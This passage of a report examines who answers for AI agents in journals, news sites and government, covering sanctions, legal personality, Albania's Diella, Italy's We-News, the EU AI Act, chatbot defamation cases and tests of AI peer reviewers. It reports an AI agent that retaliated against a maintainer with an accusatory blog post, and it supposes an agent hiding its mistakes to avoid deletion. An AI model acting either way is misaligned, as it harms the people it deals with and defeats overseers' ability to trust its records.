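An agent that explains itself meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the actor must also face possible consequences. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face a sanction. Törnberg is more doubtful, arguing that because agents are easy to copy and replace, reputation has less influence on them and sanctions are harder to enforce. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of sanctions, which can be to deter, prevent further harm, repair damage or express blame.

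Suppose the company warns the second reviewer agent that it will be deleted after three more errors. The warning might make the agent more careful, because instructions influence its behaviour, but it would do so even if the company never deleted anything. An instruction to open every cited page would probably work better. Punishing one agent also does not deter others unless someone includes the punishment in their instructions or training. If the agent did act to avoid deletion, it would have a reason to hide its mistakes. It should therefore have no control over its own log.

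Switching an agent off still prevents it from making more mistakes, whether or not it minds. But if the company replaces the second reviewer agent with another that has the same model and instructions, little will change. The company has to fix the cause of the mistakes, which may be the agent's habit of relying on summaries, the model's tendency to attribute statements to the wrong person, or both. One good correction can fix every copy of the agent at once, an advantage no employer has with human fact-checkers.

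For repair, an agent can draft a correction and perhaps publish it. It cannot pay Lund for the postponed contract, because it owns nothing.

Blame is the least suitable of the four. Blaming someone means telling them they should have acted better and expecting them to recognise it. The editor agent could write Lund a graceful apology, but it could write an equally graceful one for something it had not done, so she would have good reason to treat the apology as a message from the company. Blaming the agent could also distract from the people who kept a faulty check in use, just as blaming the overseer could.

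### Giving agents duties and property

One response to the objection that agents have nothing to lose is to give them something to lose. Companies are not human either, but the law holds them to account by letting them own property, owe duties and appear in court as defendants.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) argue for a version of this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let advanced AI systems hold property, make contracts and bring claims for wrongs done to them. Their main concern is conflict between humans and powerful AI systems with goals of their own. A system that gains from peaceful trade has a reason to avoid conflict. Owning property would also give an AI system something a court could take away as a sanction. But that sanction suits an agent that wants things and keeps its property over time. The editor agent at *Structures in Service* sorts manuscripts and email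 for a company, and losing money might not change how it does either.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make the strongest reply in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that legislators could make an AI system a legal person, but worry that the people behind it could then use it as a shield against liability, and that anyone it harmed would struggle to obtain anything from it.

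This could happen to Lund if the law allowed the company to make the editor agent the journal's legal publisher and give it €5,000. Suppose Lund proved that the false sentence cost her €30,000. If she could claim only against the agent, she would recover €5,000 at most, and the company could set up a new agent the next day. People can abuse ordinary companies in a similar way, but those companies have human directors, whom a court can question and sometimes hold personally liable.

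A supporter could answer that the law should require each agent to carry enough insurance. That would protect Lund, but the company could buy the same insurance without making the agent a legal person. Agents whose operator has disappeared are a better argument for the proposal. For example, outside people register reviewer agents with the Agentic Journal of Political Science, and one of those people could vanish after their agent causes harm. But the journal could require a deposit at registration and pay victims from it, without treating the agent as the deposit's owner. The case for legal personality seems weak for agents that edit journals today, though it may become stronger if agents start to earn and keep money with no operator behind them.

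### An AI board member and an AI minister

Two state institutions have given AI systems a formal office, which most journals have not done. One of them, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with a vote. It is unclear whether that vote has ever changed an outcome, or who would answer for it if it did. Human directors normally owe duties to the company and can lose money or their position if they breach them. SKAI faces no such penalties, so its vote could give more influence to whoever configures the system.

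Diella, Albania's AI minister, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would keep corruption out of public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services.

The legal documents were more modest. The presidential decree of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama. Article 2, in AI World's English version, also makes him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the decree of 15 September appointing the cabinet contains a similar clause. The president did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, as CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports. The constitution requires ministers to be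 natural persons, meaning human beings.

Diella's first appearance in parliament was a poor substitute for ministerial accountability. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Rama had a video shown in which the avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function. Lawmakers could not question the video, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

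There is little sign that Diella has decided anything. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Almost a year later, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) described Diella's procurement work as still in development. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (24 Ore, 2026) reports that the system had handled more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents by mid-November 2026, and describes procurement as a newly assigned task. None of the three accounts says that Diella has awarded a contract.

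Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses about Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that Diella is a software platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that the court also held that the public body or official with the legal power to take an action remains accountable when it is done through AI. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges also noted that Diella lacks the separate property and independent legal responsibility of a ministry.

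The ruling supports the view that only people and organisations can be held to account. However, ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court found it had no jurisdiction over the challenge and did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the clauses down. The case did not concern an actual procurement decision, so nobody has yet tested how the principle works for a company that loses a contract. The appointment remains in force for now, as Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) notes.

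A losing bidder could still have trouble finding the right person to hold responsible. Rama is responsible for how the system functions, but not necessarily for each result. Pérez's article, published before the ruling, reported that no named person was legally responsible for Diella's decisions. In ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), an expert argues that there should be one. Under the court's principle, the official with power over the contract would be responsible, but someone has to identify that official.

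The actress Anila Bisha is suing over harm she says Diella caused her. She licensed her face and voice for the portal's chatbot and objects to the government's use of them for an AI minister. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό» της Αλβανίας* lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the state agency that developed the system, all of which are people or organisations. Bisha wants €1 million, and a Tirana court has let her case proceed but refused to suspend Diella immediately, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

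In an interview that Ta Nea quotes, Rama praised technology for having no friends, accepting no coffee and fearing no reprisals. But if Diella fears no reprisals, threatening it with sanctions is useless. The people who build and run a machine can also still be bribed. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency behind Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

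Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports his promise that anyone with concerns can follow the process and check it manually. If the government keeps that promise, losing bidders will at least have a record to examine, but they will also need an official who must answer their questions about it.

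## Which people and companies answer in law and under professional rules

A losing bidder in Albania may have to search for the official who answers for a contract. Press law in some countries requires periodicals to name a responsible person in advance, which makes such a search unnecessary. In July 2026 the professional body for Italian journalists invoked that requirement against We-News, a news site without journalists.

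### A newspaper with no journalists

The writers at We-News, an online newspaper, are all "editorial AI agents" with names, photographs and specialisms. "Luca Moretti", for example, covers local news. The site looks like an ordinary online newspaper, with breaking news, regular features and a most-read list. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* reports that the agents rework press releases, public bulletins, agency reports and other material from the web. One story about Corsico, a town on the edge of Milan, came with an artificial picture of a seaside resort.

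Carlo Bartoli, president of the Order of Journalists, which keeps Italy's professional register, complained to the communications regulator AGCOM and the Ministry of Justice on 15 July (Grasso, 2026, *Niente direttore, niente contratti, solo IA*). He alleged that the site had no registration, no regular employment contracts and no responsible editor on the Order's register, and asked the authorities to consider a precautionary seizure. The national journalists' union and its branch in Trentino-Alto Adige filed their own complaint, and Alberto Barachini, the government's undersecretary for publishing, referred the site to AGCOM.

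The Order accepts AI in newsrooms for research, transcription, document analysis and first drafts, according to La Mia Finanza's *Il caso We-News e il giornalismo senza giornalisti* (2026). It objects that no journalist checks the sources, selects the news or takes civil, criminal and professional responsibility for what appears.

We-News names its publisher as AZ Medias Limited, which has links to an organisation registered in Hong Kong, and its editor-in-chief as David Dragesco, whose journalistic role Il Sole 24 Ore could not establish. A person harmed by an article could therefore address a complaint to them by name. Bringing an overseas company before an Italian court would be much harder, and the Order can discipline only its own members.

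Accounts differ on how openly the site discloses its use of AI. According to Key4biz's *Sito news fatto con AI*, the complaint accuses We-News of listing its "agents" without explaining that they are algorithms. Barachini described them as openly AI. Il Sole 24 Ore found a disclosure at the bottom of each article, but the Order considers that too late because readers may already believe that professionals wrote the text. The Order's complaint about deception therefore depends partly on where on the page the disclosure must appear.

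The site was still online on 17 July, and neither AGCOM nor the ministry appears to have announced a decision since. So far, the case shows what the Order believes the law requires, but the law may require less.

Registration is probably the weakest part of the complaint. Printed periodicals must register with a court, but under a 2003 decree online ones need to register only if they want state support (Melzi d'Eril, 2024, *L'applicabilità della disciplina prevista per la stampa a Internet*). Another provision defines an "online daily" as a registered title whose responsible editor belongs to the Order (quoted in Tresca, 2017, *Il diritto di informazione nell'era digitale*). We-News apparently does not meet that definition, but that is different from breaking a rule against publishing news. The complaint may therefore have a better chance if it focuses on the claim that We-News misleads readers.

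### What a responsible editor risks in Italy

Article 57 of the Italian criminal code gives the responsible editor of a periodical a strong reason to read what the periodical publishes. An editor who fails to exercise the control needed to prevent crimes through the publication is guilty of negligence if someone commits one. The penalty is the one for the crime itself, reduced by up to a third. Catalisano (2018) describes the editor's duty as an obligation to know everything the periodical publishes.

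Italian courts disagree about whether the offence applies online:

- In 2010 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary criminal cases, decided that it did not. The press law of 1948 defines the press in terms of printed copies, and judges may not extend a criminal offence to similar cases by analogy. The court also doubted that an editor could control a website that changes constantly.
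- In 2015 the same court's joint chambers gave "press" a wider meaning that includes professional news online. They did so to give registered online newspapers the constitutional protection against seizure that printed newspapers already had.
- In judgment 13398 of 2018, the Corte di Cassazione (2018) relied on the wider meaning to apply Article 57 to online editors.
- In November 2022 the Milan Court of Appeal refused to follow this approach. The case concerned online articles claiming that a television presenter had gambled away his fortune. Vimercati (2023), in *Revirement dei giudici di merito*, explains the court's reasoning: judges may interpret "press" broadly to protect people, but only parliament may create a new offence.

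The Milan court has the better argument on the wording of the law, as both Vimercati and Melzi d'Eril conclude. Melzi d'Eril also points out an awkward consequence of the wider meaning. The joint chambers recognised an online newspaper partly by its registration, but online newspapers do not have to register, so an editor could avoid Article 57 by not registering. We-News might benefit from this, though it would then have trouble claiming the protection against seizure that the joint chambers gave to registered newspapers.

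In an opinion piece, Key4biz asks what would have happened if the owners of We-News had hired a registered journalist as responsible editor. The site would have met the formal requirement without changing how it produced its stories. If Article 57 applied, the new editor would have taken on a serious personal risk, and a sensible one would have insisted on reading the stories or slowing their publication. If it did not apply, the owners could have paid a journalist just for the use of their name.

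Agents also complicate the argument from 2010 about control. Nobody has time to read every story on a site where agents publish all day, but that is partly the operator's doing, because the operator sets the pace and could hold each story until someone has read it.

Another difficulty is that Article 57 applies only if someone has committed a crime. Defamation in Italy requires intent, and a language model presumably cannot have intent in the legal sense. If an agent invented an accusation and no human noticed, a defence lawyer could argue that nobody had committed defamation, so there was no crime for the editor to prevent. Courts might reject this argument because accepting it would make careless automation legally safer than careless reporting, but the article's wording leaves room for it.

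The penalties have also become milder. In judgment 150, the Corte costituzionale (2021) struck down a provision that punished serious press defamation with both a fine and one to six years in prison. One of the cases before the court involved the editor-in-chief of a daily newspaper.

Civil claims for money are often more useful to the person harmed. D'Arena and Apa report that in 2022 the Court of Cassation reversed a lower court's decision to reject a man's claim against an editor-in-chief because he had not proved the article untrue. This matters to someone in Hanne Lund's position, who may find it hard to prove a negative, though in her case page 41 settles the question.

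### The European duty to label AI-generated text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the reader's side. Anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text, and publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. The duty falls on the "deployer", who corresponds roughly to the operator here. It does not apply if both of these conditions hold:

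- the text has gone through human review or editorial control;
- a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments the EU adopted that summer postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change this date. The Order of Journalists filed its complaint 18 days before the duty took effect, so it could not rely on it.

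The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use what its system produces, so a publisher in Hong Kong is not automatically exempt. Breaches of the transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small companies. Article 50(5) requires clear disclosure by the time the reader first sees the content, so a note at the bottom of an article, like the one Il Sole 24 Ore describes, may well come too late. The newspaper's own English article about We-News has the label "Translated by AI" near the top.

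Under Article 50(4) of the Act, a news site may publish text without human review as long as it labels the text. This contradicts the Key4biz opinion piece, which claims that European rules allow no AI service without identifiable professional supervision. Publishers still have an incentive to review their articles, because reviewed articles are exempt from the label, which might put readers off.

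It is less clear how much review is enough. In December 2025 the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Under the draft, a publisher relying on the exemption would record who holds editorial responsibility, what staff and procedures it uses for review, and which version of the text someone approved and when. Such a record would show that a review took place, but not how many errors it caught. The draft indicates what officials had in mind at that stage, but it does not bind a court.

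If the Act applied to RuntimeWire, the site would have a good claim to the exemption, since its founder approves each story and accepts responsibility under his byline. Redazione Zero's claim is less certain, because its publisher accepts responsibility and sets the editorial rules, but nobody reads a story before it appears. He could argue that the rules amount to "editorial control", because the Act requires review *or* control. A regulator could reply that control means control over each individual text. Labelling everything as AI-generated would be safer, and would do little harm to a site that already advertises its use of agents.

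Article 50(4) would not help Lund, whose complaint is mostly about who selected and checked the footbridge article. The duty depends on who wrote the text, and a human consultant wrote this one, even though agents reviewed and accepted it. *Structures in Service* could therefore comply without telling readers that no person had decided to publish it.

### False statements and the companies behind them

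Courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that a chatbot is legally responsible for its own actions. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

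Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

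The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also involved a customer who relied on advice, whereas Lund had no dealings with the journal before it published a claim about her. The reasoning still seems sound for an editor agent. *Structures in Service* chose to let the agent accept articles under the journal's name, and it would be odd if the company could benefit from that arrangement but shift the liability to the agent.

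A German case is closer to Lund's. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business information portal whose software had wrongly linked a company to a notice about deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that the process was automatic, but the court held it directly responsible because it had deliberately used the software to produce and publish the information. The software was simpler than a modern AI agent, but that hardly weakens the argument, since the operator of a less predictable system has, if anything, more reason to check the result.

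Claims against the companies that build models have had mixed results. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters stood accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several reasons:

- The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and quickly established that the claim was false. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.
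- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had knowingly or recklessly spread a falsehood, which he needed to show as a public figure.
- He had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages. The journalist never published the claim.

Each of these reasons applies differently to Lund's case. The journal presented the sentence as part of an article it had accepted after review. Her client took it seriously enough to postpone a contract. The company knew from its January test that its source checker sometimes read the wrong document, so it would struggle to show that it had been careful. *Walters* is therefore mainly useful to the model provider, which had told its customers about the weakness and had no part in publishing the article.

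Other disputes have ended without a full judgment. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, after its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and took him on as an adviser on political bias. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court provisionally ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim, which it had made publicly on the social network X, about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The settlement sets no precedent and the order was temporary, but the two cases suggest that a company's risk grows once a false statement reaches the public or the company has received a complaint.

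Lund's prospects would also depend on the country. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied it to ordinary editorial choices, including whether to publish or withdraw a text. The company behind *Structures in Service* could argue that it merely selected the article and that the consultant supplied the false sentence. The argument would be much weaker if an agent had written or rewritten the sentence.

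In the EU, a company that merely stores other people's content can also escape liability, but only if it acts quickly once it learns that the content is illegal. A journal that selects and reviews its articles does not look much like a neutral host. The company might reply that no human chose the article, but the editor agent was following the company's instructions. Lund's letter should settle the question anyway, because the company cannot plausibly claim ignorance after receiving it. If the editor agent filed her letter under general enquiries and nobody opened it for a month, the company would have difficulty defending the delay.

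### What product liability covers

Lund might also consider suing over the software itself. The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks promising because it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

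The range of harm it covers is much narrower: death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Damage to reputation is not on the list, and the directive's introductory text rules out liability for purely economic loss on its own. Lund's postponed contract is an economic loss that follows from damage to her reputation, so the directive would not help her even if the agents had gone on sale after the deadline.

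Her position might change if the article caused a medically recognised illness such as depression. She would still have to show that a defective product caused the illness, and the directive does not treat information as a product. The company could argue that a false sentence in an article is information, and she could reply that the defect was in the software that checked it. A court would have to draw the line between information and product. For the same reason, the directive is much better suited to claims about machinery damaged by an AI system than to claims about harm to someone's career.

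The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and show that an AI system had caused their loss, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People harmed by editorial agents therefore depend mostly on national defamation and negligence law, which lawmakers wrote with human publishers in mind.

### When nobody knows who the operator is

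All of these claims require a defendant. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python graphics library Matplotlib, found out how hard it can be to identify one.

An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun had proposed a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project expected a human to understand and take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology, which did little to clarify who had set up the agent.

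Later that month, someone anonymously claimed to be the operator. They called the agent a social experiment, denied ordering the attack and claimed not to have read the post before it appeared. The agent's instructions had encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. If the account is true, the operator did not choose Shambaugh as a target, but did set up an agent that was likely to quarrel with somebody and then left it unsupervised. The operator would then be in the same position as the dog owner in the previous section, except that nobody knows who the operator is.

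A court can sometimes order a website host or a model provider to reveal who holds an account. This takes money and time, and the account may be under a false name or belong to someone in another country. A host can remove the post sooner, but removal doesn't compensate the victim or stop the operator from starting again elsewhere. Much of the post was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, which is harder to sue over than a false statement of fact, so a lawsuit might have failed even if the operator had been found.

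In its coverage of the affair, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never said, which a reporter had obtained from an AI tool. Within days, the site withdrew the article and its editor-in-chief apologised publicly. Unlike the blog that wronged Shambaugh the same week, which had only an agent that could apologise, Ars Technica had a known editor with a reputation to protect and the power to act.

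Agent-run journals that accept reviewer agents from outsiders could verify each operator's identity at registration and keep it private unless a serious complaint made disclosure necessary. This would deter some harmless hobbyists, but it would leave far fewer agents with no identifiable person to answer for them.

### What professional bodies expect of journals

Professional rules can require more than the law does, but the bodies that issue them usually have less power to enforce them. The two most important bodies for scholarly journals are the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow.

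Both have held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author. COPE's reasons are that a tool cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and answer for the whole text, including any part a tool produced. Agent-run journals that list agents as authors openly depart from this rule.

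The rules for reviewers and editors deal largely with confidentiality. ICMJE warns that uploading a manuscript to an AI tool may breach confidentiality, and expects reviewers to ask the journal for permission before using one. These rules are written for humans who might consult a tool, so they do not fit *Structures in Service*, where the reviewers are agents and the company itself sends them the manuscript.

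The guidance has gaps even for human reviewers. Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, argued in June 2026 that COPE should give reviewers practical instructions on AI instead of leaving them unsure what is allowed. She believes that many already use it quietly to summarise manuscripts or check statistics, and that bans only hide the practice. Her employer develops AI tools for checking manuscripts, so she has some stake in the question. An editor who commented on her post said that publishers use AI for quality control but forbid their editors to use it even to check the formatting of references.

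Under Vicario's proposed rules, human reviewers would remain fully responsible for their reports, and journals would write this into their agreements with them. AI could help with summaries, language and structure, but could not replace human judgement about novelty, significance or rigour. The first reviewer agent at *Structures in Service* goes well beyond that limit, because it checks an article's methods and recommends whether to accept it. The journal also has nobody who could sign such an agreement, much as it had nobody to provide Floridi's signature.

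If *Structures in Service* belonged to COPE, Lund could complain to COPE that the journal had not followed its guidance on corrections. COPE can examine how a member handled a complaint and, in serious cases, end its membership, but it cannot order the company to pay her. A journal outside COPE can ignore its rules, though careful authors may prefer to publish elsewhere.

### Duties in employment contracts and arbitration

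A contract can give such rules more force. Politico's agreement with its journalists' union required 60 days' notice of new technology that would materially affect their work, and human oversight when the newsroom used AI for newsgathering. The union took Politico to arbitration over two products. One published live AI-generated summaries of political events in 2024, including the Democratic convention. The other used Politico's journalism to generate policy reports for paying subscribers.

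In November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement by introducing the products without the required notice and bargaining, and by publishing their output without adequate human oversight. He also judged that output by the newsroom's own accuracy standards. Otherwise, a company could avoid its editorial rules by having a product team publish the text instead of a journalist.

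The ruling binds only Politico and the union, and it rests on clauses that most newsrooms do not have. It is still one of the clearest examples of enforcing a duty of human review. The union had negotiated the duty in advance, was watching for breaches, and could take the company to arbitration. Readers misled by an AI summary would have had none of these advantages, and neither would the five staff of *Structures in Service*, whose company has no publicly known union.

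Arbitrators have their own duties. Parties choose an arbitrator partly for that person's judgement, so handing the decision to a chatbot without their consent could take away what they agreed to. John LaPaglia accused his arbitrator of this in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a petition filed in a federal court in California in April 2025. He had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, and asked the court to set the award aside.

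LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. According to him, the arbitrator had told a story about using ChatGPT to write a short article, had wanted to finish the case before a trip, and had issued a long award soon after receiving the final briefs. LaPaglia also claimed that the award mentioned facts that were not in the record, and that ChatGPT had classified a passage as probably AI-generated. That classification is very weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI-generated text. The facts from outside the record are better evidence that something went wrong, though human arbitrators also make such mistakes.

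LaPaglia also had limited legal grounds for challenging the award, since the Federal Arbitration Act does not let an American court set an award aside merely because it is wrong. LaPaglia relied on a provision about arbitrators who exceed their powers, arguing that the parties had agreed to a human decision. That argument would hardly work against the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, because both parties consent to that system beforehand and a human signs the award. But if the human signed without reading the draft, the losing party could complain that it did not get the human review it had agreed to.

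American arbitrators are generally immune from damages over their decisions. A party who proves improper delegation may therefore win a new hearing but no compensation from the arbitrator. A saved draft of the award would be much better evidence of delegation than guesses based on writing style.

### Who may owe Hanne Lund what

Suppose that *Structures in Service* and Lund are in the same EU country. Her most realistic claims are against the author and the company, and she will probably start with the company because it can correct the article the same day. The company is both publisher and operator, so she doesn't have to argue about which of two businesses was at fault. If the company pays her, it may recover part of the money from the author, depending on their contract. The section on corrections covers any separate right to challenge an automated decision.

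The following table is a rough guide, since defamation law differs considerably from one country to another.

| Party | What it may owe Lund | Where the law is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher (the company) | A prompt correction or withdrawal; compensation for the postponed contract if she proves the loss and national law allows it | Whether relying on agents' checks can count as reasonable care, and whether press rules apply to a small online journal |
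| Operator (the same company) | Compensation for careless checking, with the January test as strong evidence; in practice, also a working source check | How to divide liability when the publisher and the operator are different companies |
| Overseer | Probably nothing directly, since the company would normally answer for her work; she may owe the company an explanation | Whether the power to stop an article makes her legally an editor, especially where editors face criminal liability for failing to supervise |
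| Author | A retraction and possibly compensation, because he made the claim without reopening the report | How far his honest belief protects him, and how much of the loss he should bear |
| Model provider | Probably nothing: it did not publish the claim, it warned customers about this type of error, and product liability does not cover her loss | Whether a general warning is enough if the provider knows that customers use the model to check claims about real people |

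## How good the agents' judgement is, and what their agreement is worth

*Structures in Service* could try to defend itself against Hanne Lund by saying that it reasonably relied on its agents' checks. The strength of that defence depends partly on how good such checks are. The editor agent accepted the article after two favourable reviews, so it also depends on how much a second reviewer adds to the first.

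### What a judgement can be scored against

Checking whether a reviewer is accurate requires a standard to compare its verdicts with. Four standards are common, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Yardstick | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Someone inserts known mistakes into texts and counts how many the agent finds | False alarms about sound passages, and kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
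| Later replication | Someone repeats the work and sees whether the result holds | Work that nobody can or does repeat, and whether the result was worth having |
| Expert re-review | A better-informed person examines the decision again | The expert's own mistakes and tastes; it also costs too much for more than a sample |
| Past human decisions | Someone compares the agent's verdicts with those of earlier reviewers or editors | Whatever the humans got wrong, because the agent scores well by repeating it |

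Past decisions are the easiest standard to judge agents against, since journals have years of them on file, but they include many mistakes. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a Stanford-led study of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI tool counted an average of 5.9 objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations, per paper presented there in 2025. Some of these may be false alarms, but human reviewers accepted the papers containing the real errors, and an agent that matched their decisions perfectly would have accepted them too.

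Replication avoids this problem, but an agent can fail to reproduce a sound result because data are missing or because it makes a mistake. According to Qazinform, SAI Labs used agents to rerun experiments from 168 papers that ICML, another AI conference, had chosen for oral presentation in 2026. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. A failed replication is a good reason to re-examine a reviewer's decision, but it does not prove that the decision was wrong.

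Some claims suit only certain yardsticks. Nobody can replicate who approved a bridge bearing, but anyone can open page 41.

### Finding planted errors

The largest test of AI reviewers on live submissions took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built for it. The system examines a paper in five stages, using a tool for running code in two of them and web search in another. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

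To measure which errors the review system catches, the team had a language model insert errors into papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 test papers with one error each. Another model then judged whether each review had identified the error. For comparison, the team had a model review the same test papers from a single prompt.

| Where the error was | Single prompt found | Full system found |
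|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the argument) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations (the experiments) | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance (including the relation to earlier work) | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The gap between the two columns suggests that the design of the review process matters a great deal. The full system still missed more than a third of the errors. It found some of these at an earlier stage but left them out of the final review. For example, the significance stage found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review included only 45%.

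The test probably favours the system somewhat, because models both planted the errors and scored the reviews. The test could not have included a mistake that no model would think of. The detection rates also don't measure how often the system criticised something that was correct.

A medical study from 2026 produced much higher scores. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes the study, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his team reused an experiment from 2008. In that experiment, 607 human reviewers read three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained planted methodological flaws, and they found 27% of the flaws. Of the 15 language models Rust's team tested, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half.

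The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, who had not been asked to list every flaw. A reviewer who finds one fatal problem may sensibly recommend rejection and stop reading, whereas a language model keeps checking for others, as the computer scientist Nihar Shah told *Science*. The models could also draw on standards for clinical trials that did not exist in 2008. Their training data might have included discussions of the original experiment, although scores of up to 99% on 58 trials published in 2026 make that a less likely explanation for their performance.

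These results are strong evidence that current models can find methodological flaws in a text when told to look for them. They are weaker evidence about the footbridge article, whose crucial mistake was visible only in another document. The company's own January test is more relevant. In that test, the second reviewer agent missed six of 40 wrong citations, or 15%, but with so few articles its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

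### Three AI reviewers at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, the October 2025 conference with AI agents as authors and reviewers, compared AI verdicts with human ones. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

1. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete.
2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 separately scored each of the other 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The organisers had adjusted the reviewers' shared instructions to bring their scores closer to those of past human reviewers at another conference.
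3. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.
4. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

The AI reviewers differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.48, where 0 means their scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. GPT-5's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. In one review, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only the favourable results.

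These gaps are weaker evidence about accuracy than they seem, because the experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had liked. Selecting papers with high AI scores favours those the AI reviewers had overrated, so the experts were bound to look harsher in comparison. A more serious problem is that no expert checked the 174 papers below the threshold, so these figures can't show whether the AI reviewers turned down an excellent paper.

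The blogger Anand used AI tools to analyse the published reviews. By his count, the three reviewers disagreed wildly on almost half of the papers, yet all 751 AI reviews had the maximum confidence score, five out of five. A confidence score that never changes is useless for deciding which reviews to double-check. His argument that averaging fails because the generous reviewer outweighs the others is only partly right, since a reviewer that adds the same amount to every paper's score lifts more papers over a fixed threshold but does not change their order.

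### Do AI reviews beat human ones?

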